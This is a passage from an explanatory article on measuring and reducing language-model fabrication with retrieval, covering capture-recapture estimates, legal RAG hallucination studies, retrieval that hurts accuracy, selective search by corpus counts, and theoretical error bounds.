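The formula assumes that being in one source doesn't make a person more likely to be in the other. This is usually false, because famous people are more likely to be in both. In the next example, the two sources are independent within each group but not overall.

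| Residents | True number | Chance of being in each source | In each source | In both | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 1,620 | 2,000 |
| Others | 8,000 | 20% | 1,600 | 320 | 8,000 |
| Everyone together | 10,000 | | 3,400 | 1,940 | about 5,960 |

Without the split, the formula misses 40% of the town and puts each source's coverage at 57% instead of 34%. Estimating each group separately solves the problem here, but real groups are never this uniform, so some bias will usually remain. Sources that specialise in different people cause the opposite error. An encyclopedia of athletes and one of politicians share few names, so the formula overestimates the total. The formula is also very unreliable when the sources share fewer than about ten facts.

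Capture–recapture gives every person equal weight, but a fabrication rate depends on which people users ask about. If the second source is a random sample of users' questions whose answers aren't in the corpus, M/B is the result of the lookup test. Random sampling removes the need to assume independence, so the lookup test is the better choice when real questions are available.

### Legal research tools

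Some vendors of legal research tools have claimed that retrieval eliminates hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools between March and May 2024. They preregistered 202 questions so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer's claims.

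| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Magesh and colleagues say Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because it searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes.

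The other two tools had much larger collections but failed in different ways. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. Westlaw often found relevant documents but misread them, and in one answer it stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. In a separate trial, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It found a real case, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther, and credited Wilgarten with the opinion.

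Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, most of which require legal interpretation. Only 30 of the 202 ask for simple facts, so these rates are not forecasts for questions about birthdays.

More recent models still make such errors. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested two search methods with each of four models on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. With keyword search, 20.1% of GPT-5's answers on data protection and 8.3% of those on the civil code contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. In the worst combination, which used Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 48.3%.

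Long answers account for much of GPT-5's 20.1%. Its answers on data protection made about 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported or contradicted. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one error. The 1.5% is therefore the better figure to compare with a forecast for single facts.

The best search method also depended on the model. Replacing keyword search with search by meaning raised GPT-5's rate on data protection from 20.1% to 36.2%, but lowered GPT-4's from 30.9% to 20.1%. A developer therefore has to test the search method and the model together.

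### Misreading a document

Models often make errors even when they have the right document. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) used 2,700 answers, summaries and descriptions that models had written from a given source. Human annotators had found unsupported content in 943 of them (35%). This figure overstates fabrication in the sense used here, because an unsupported statement may be true.

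Checking each claim against the source afterwards helps, but it can remove much of the answer. In answers that a detector had already flagged, Mulakkayala and colleagues' checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged had no marked error. Deleting every flagged claim left only 64% of the text. Rewriting claims where possible kept 80%, but left more unsupported content.

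### When retrieval makes answers worse

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding three retrieved passages cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 29.5% to 12.9% on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Retrieval therefore spoiled at least 56% of the answers the model had right without it, and more if it also corrected some errors. That is far above the 12% at which retrieval stops being worthwhile in the running example. This result isn't typical, however, as the same method raised OLMo 2 7B's accuracy from 20.1% to 23.7%.

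Web search also lowered the scores of two OpenAI models on these questions, and did more damage on a second set, HotpotQA.

| Model | First set, no search | First set, web search | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1% | 48.3% | 37.7% | 19.8% |

Min and colleagues blame noisy search results. The scoring may also have contributed, because an answer had to match the expected words exactly, and a model that has just read several web pages may phrase its answer differently. To measure h properly, a developer should ask the same questions with and without retrieval, grade the answers by meaning, and count how many correct answers become wrong with retrieval.

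Searching more often doesn't always help. In *SoK*, a survey of systems that search repeatedly, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) note that irrelevant passages can distract a model and that models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. Repeated searches can correct a bad query, but an early mistake can carry over into later steps. In Min and colleagues' tests, one search raised OLMo 2 7B's HotpotQA score from 22.6% to 29.7%, while searching after every sentence lowered it to 14.5%.

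### Searching only for rare entities

If retrieval can spoil known answers, it makes sense to search only when the model probably doesn't know the answer, which corpus counts can help determine. Min and colleagues' system uses Infini-gram to count how often the people, places and works in a question appear in OLMo 2's four-trillion-token corpus. If the average count is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia before answering. It then checks each sentence as the model writes it. If a sentence links two names that never appear close together in the corpus, the system searches again and rewrites the sentence.

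With only the initial count, OLMo 2 7B answered 27.6% of the first set correctly and averaged 0.76 searches per question. When it searched once for every question, it answered 23.7% correctly. Adding the sentence checks raised the score to 32.7%. For names that appeared at most ten times in the corpus, the full system scored 10 to 17 percentage points higher than the model without retrieval.

The counts also helped with models whose corpora are private. Using OLMo 2's corpus as a substitute, the system raised GPT-5-chat's score from 50.1% to 59.7%. Min and colleagues attribute the gain to the large overlap between web corpora, which is encouraging for outsiders who can only count facts in open corpora. They showed that the counts are useful for deciding when to search, but didn't test whether singleton rates predict how often a model fabricates.

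Selective search can reduce fabrication in the running example. If the system searches only for people whom the corpus mentions at most once, it searches on about 25 of every 100 questions, and the model already knows the answers to 10 of them. Searching causes the model to fabricate on 2% of the questions it could already answer, which adds 0.2 points to the fabrication rate, compared with 1.7 points if the system searches every time. The total rate is 4.9% instead of 6.4%.

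### Does the theorem cover models that search?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) write that their error analysis applies to "search-and-retrieval language models". This is true of Theorem 1, which relates a model's error rate to how well it can tell valid answers from false ones, because the theorem covers any system that assigns probabilities to answers, including a model that searches a fixed collection. But a classifier based on that system can also search the collection, so it makes fewer mistakes about the facts in it, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate.

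Theorem 2, which uses the singleton rate, doesn't carry over to retrieval in the same way, because it assumes that the system learns about the answers only from the corpus, and a collection provides more information. Adding the collection to the corpus and recounting the singletons won't generally work either, because the Good–Turing estimate needs independent draws from one source.

The central argument still holds for facts that are in neither place. If no document gives Finn's birthday, neither training nor searching depends on the date, so the classifier can't do better than chance. On average, then,

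error rate ≥ mass in neither the corpus nor the collection − 2/F − δ,

where F is the smallest number of false answers to any question and δ measures miscalibration. In the running example the bound is 3% − 0.5% − δ, or 2.5% if δ is zero. The 4.7% from the worked example is higher because it includes failures of search and reading. The bound also requires that the collection contain no clues to the missing answers and stay the same throughout, which the live web doesn't.

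The condition on δ is harder to justify for a system with retrieval. Pretraining keeps δ small for a base model, but nothing comparable keeps it small once developers add a search program and train the model to use it. A developer who wants to apply the bound therefore has to measure δ for the whole system.

Kalai and colleagues argue that search isn't a complete solution because tests with right-or-wrong scoring still reward a guess whenever a search fails to give a confident answer, and because search may not help with errors such as miscounting letters. This argument, which uses neither calibration nor singletons, explains why a model with retrieval might still fabricate but doesn't predict how often.
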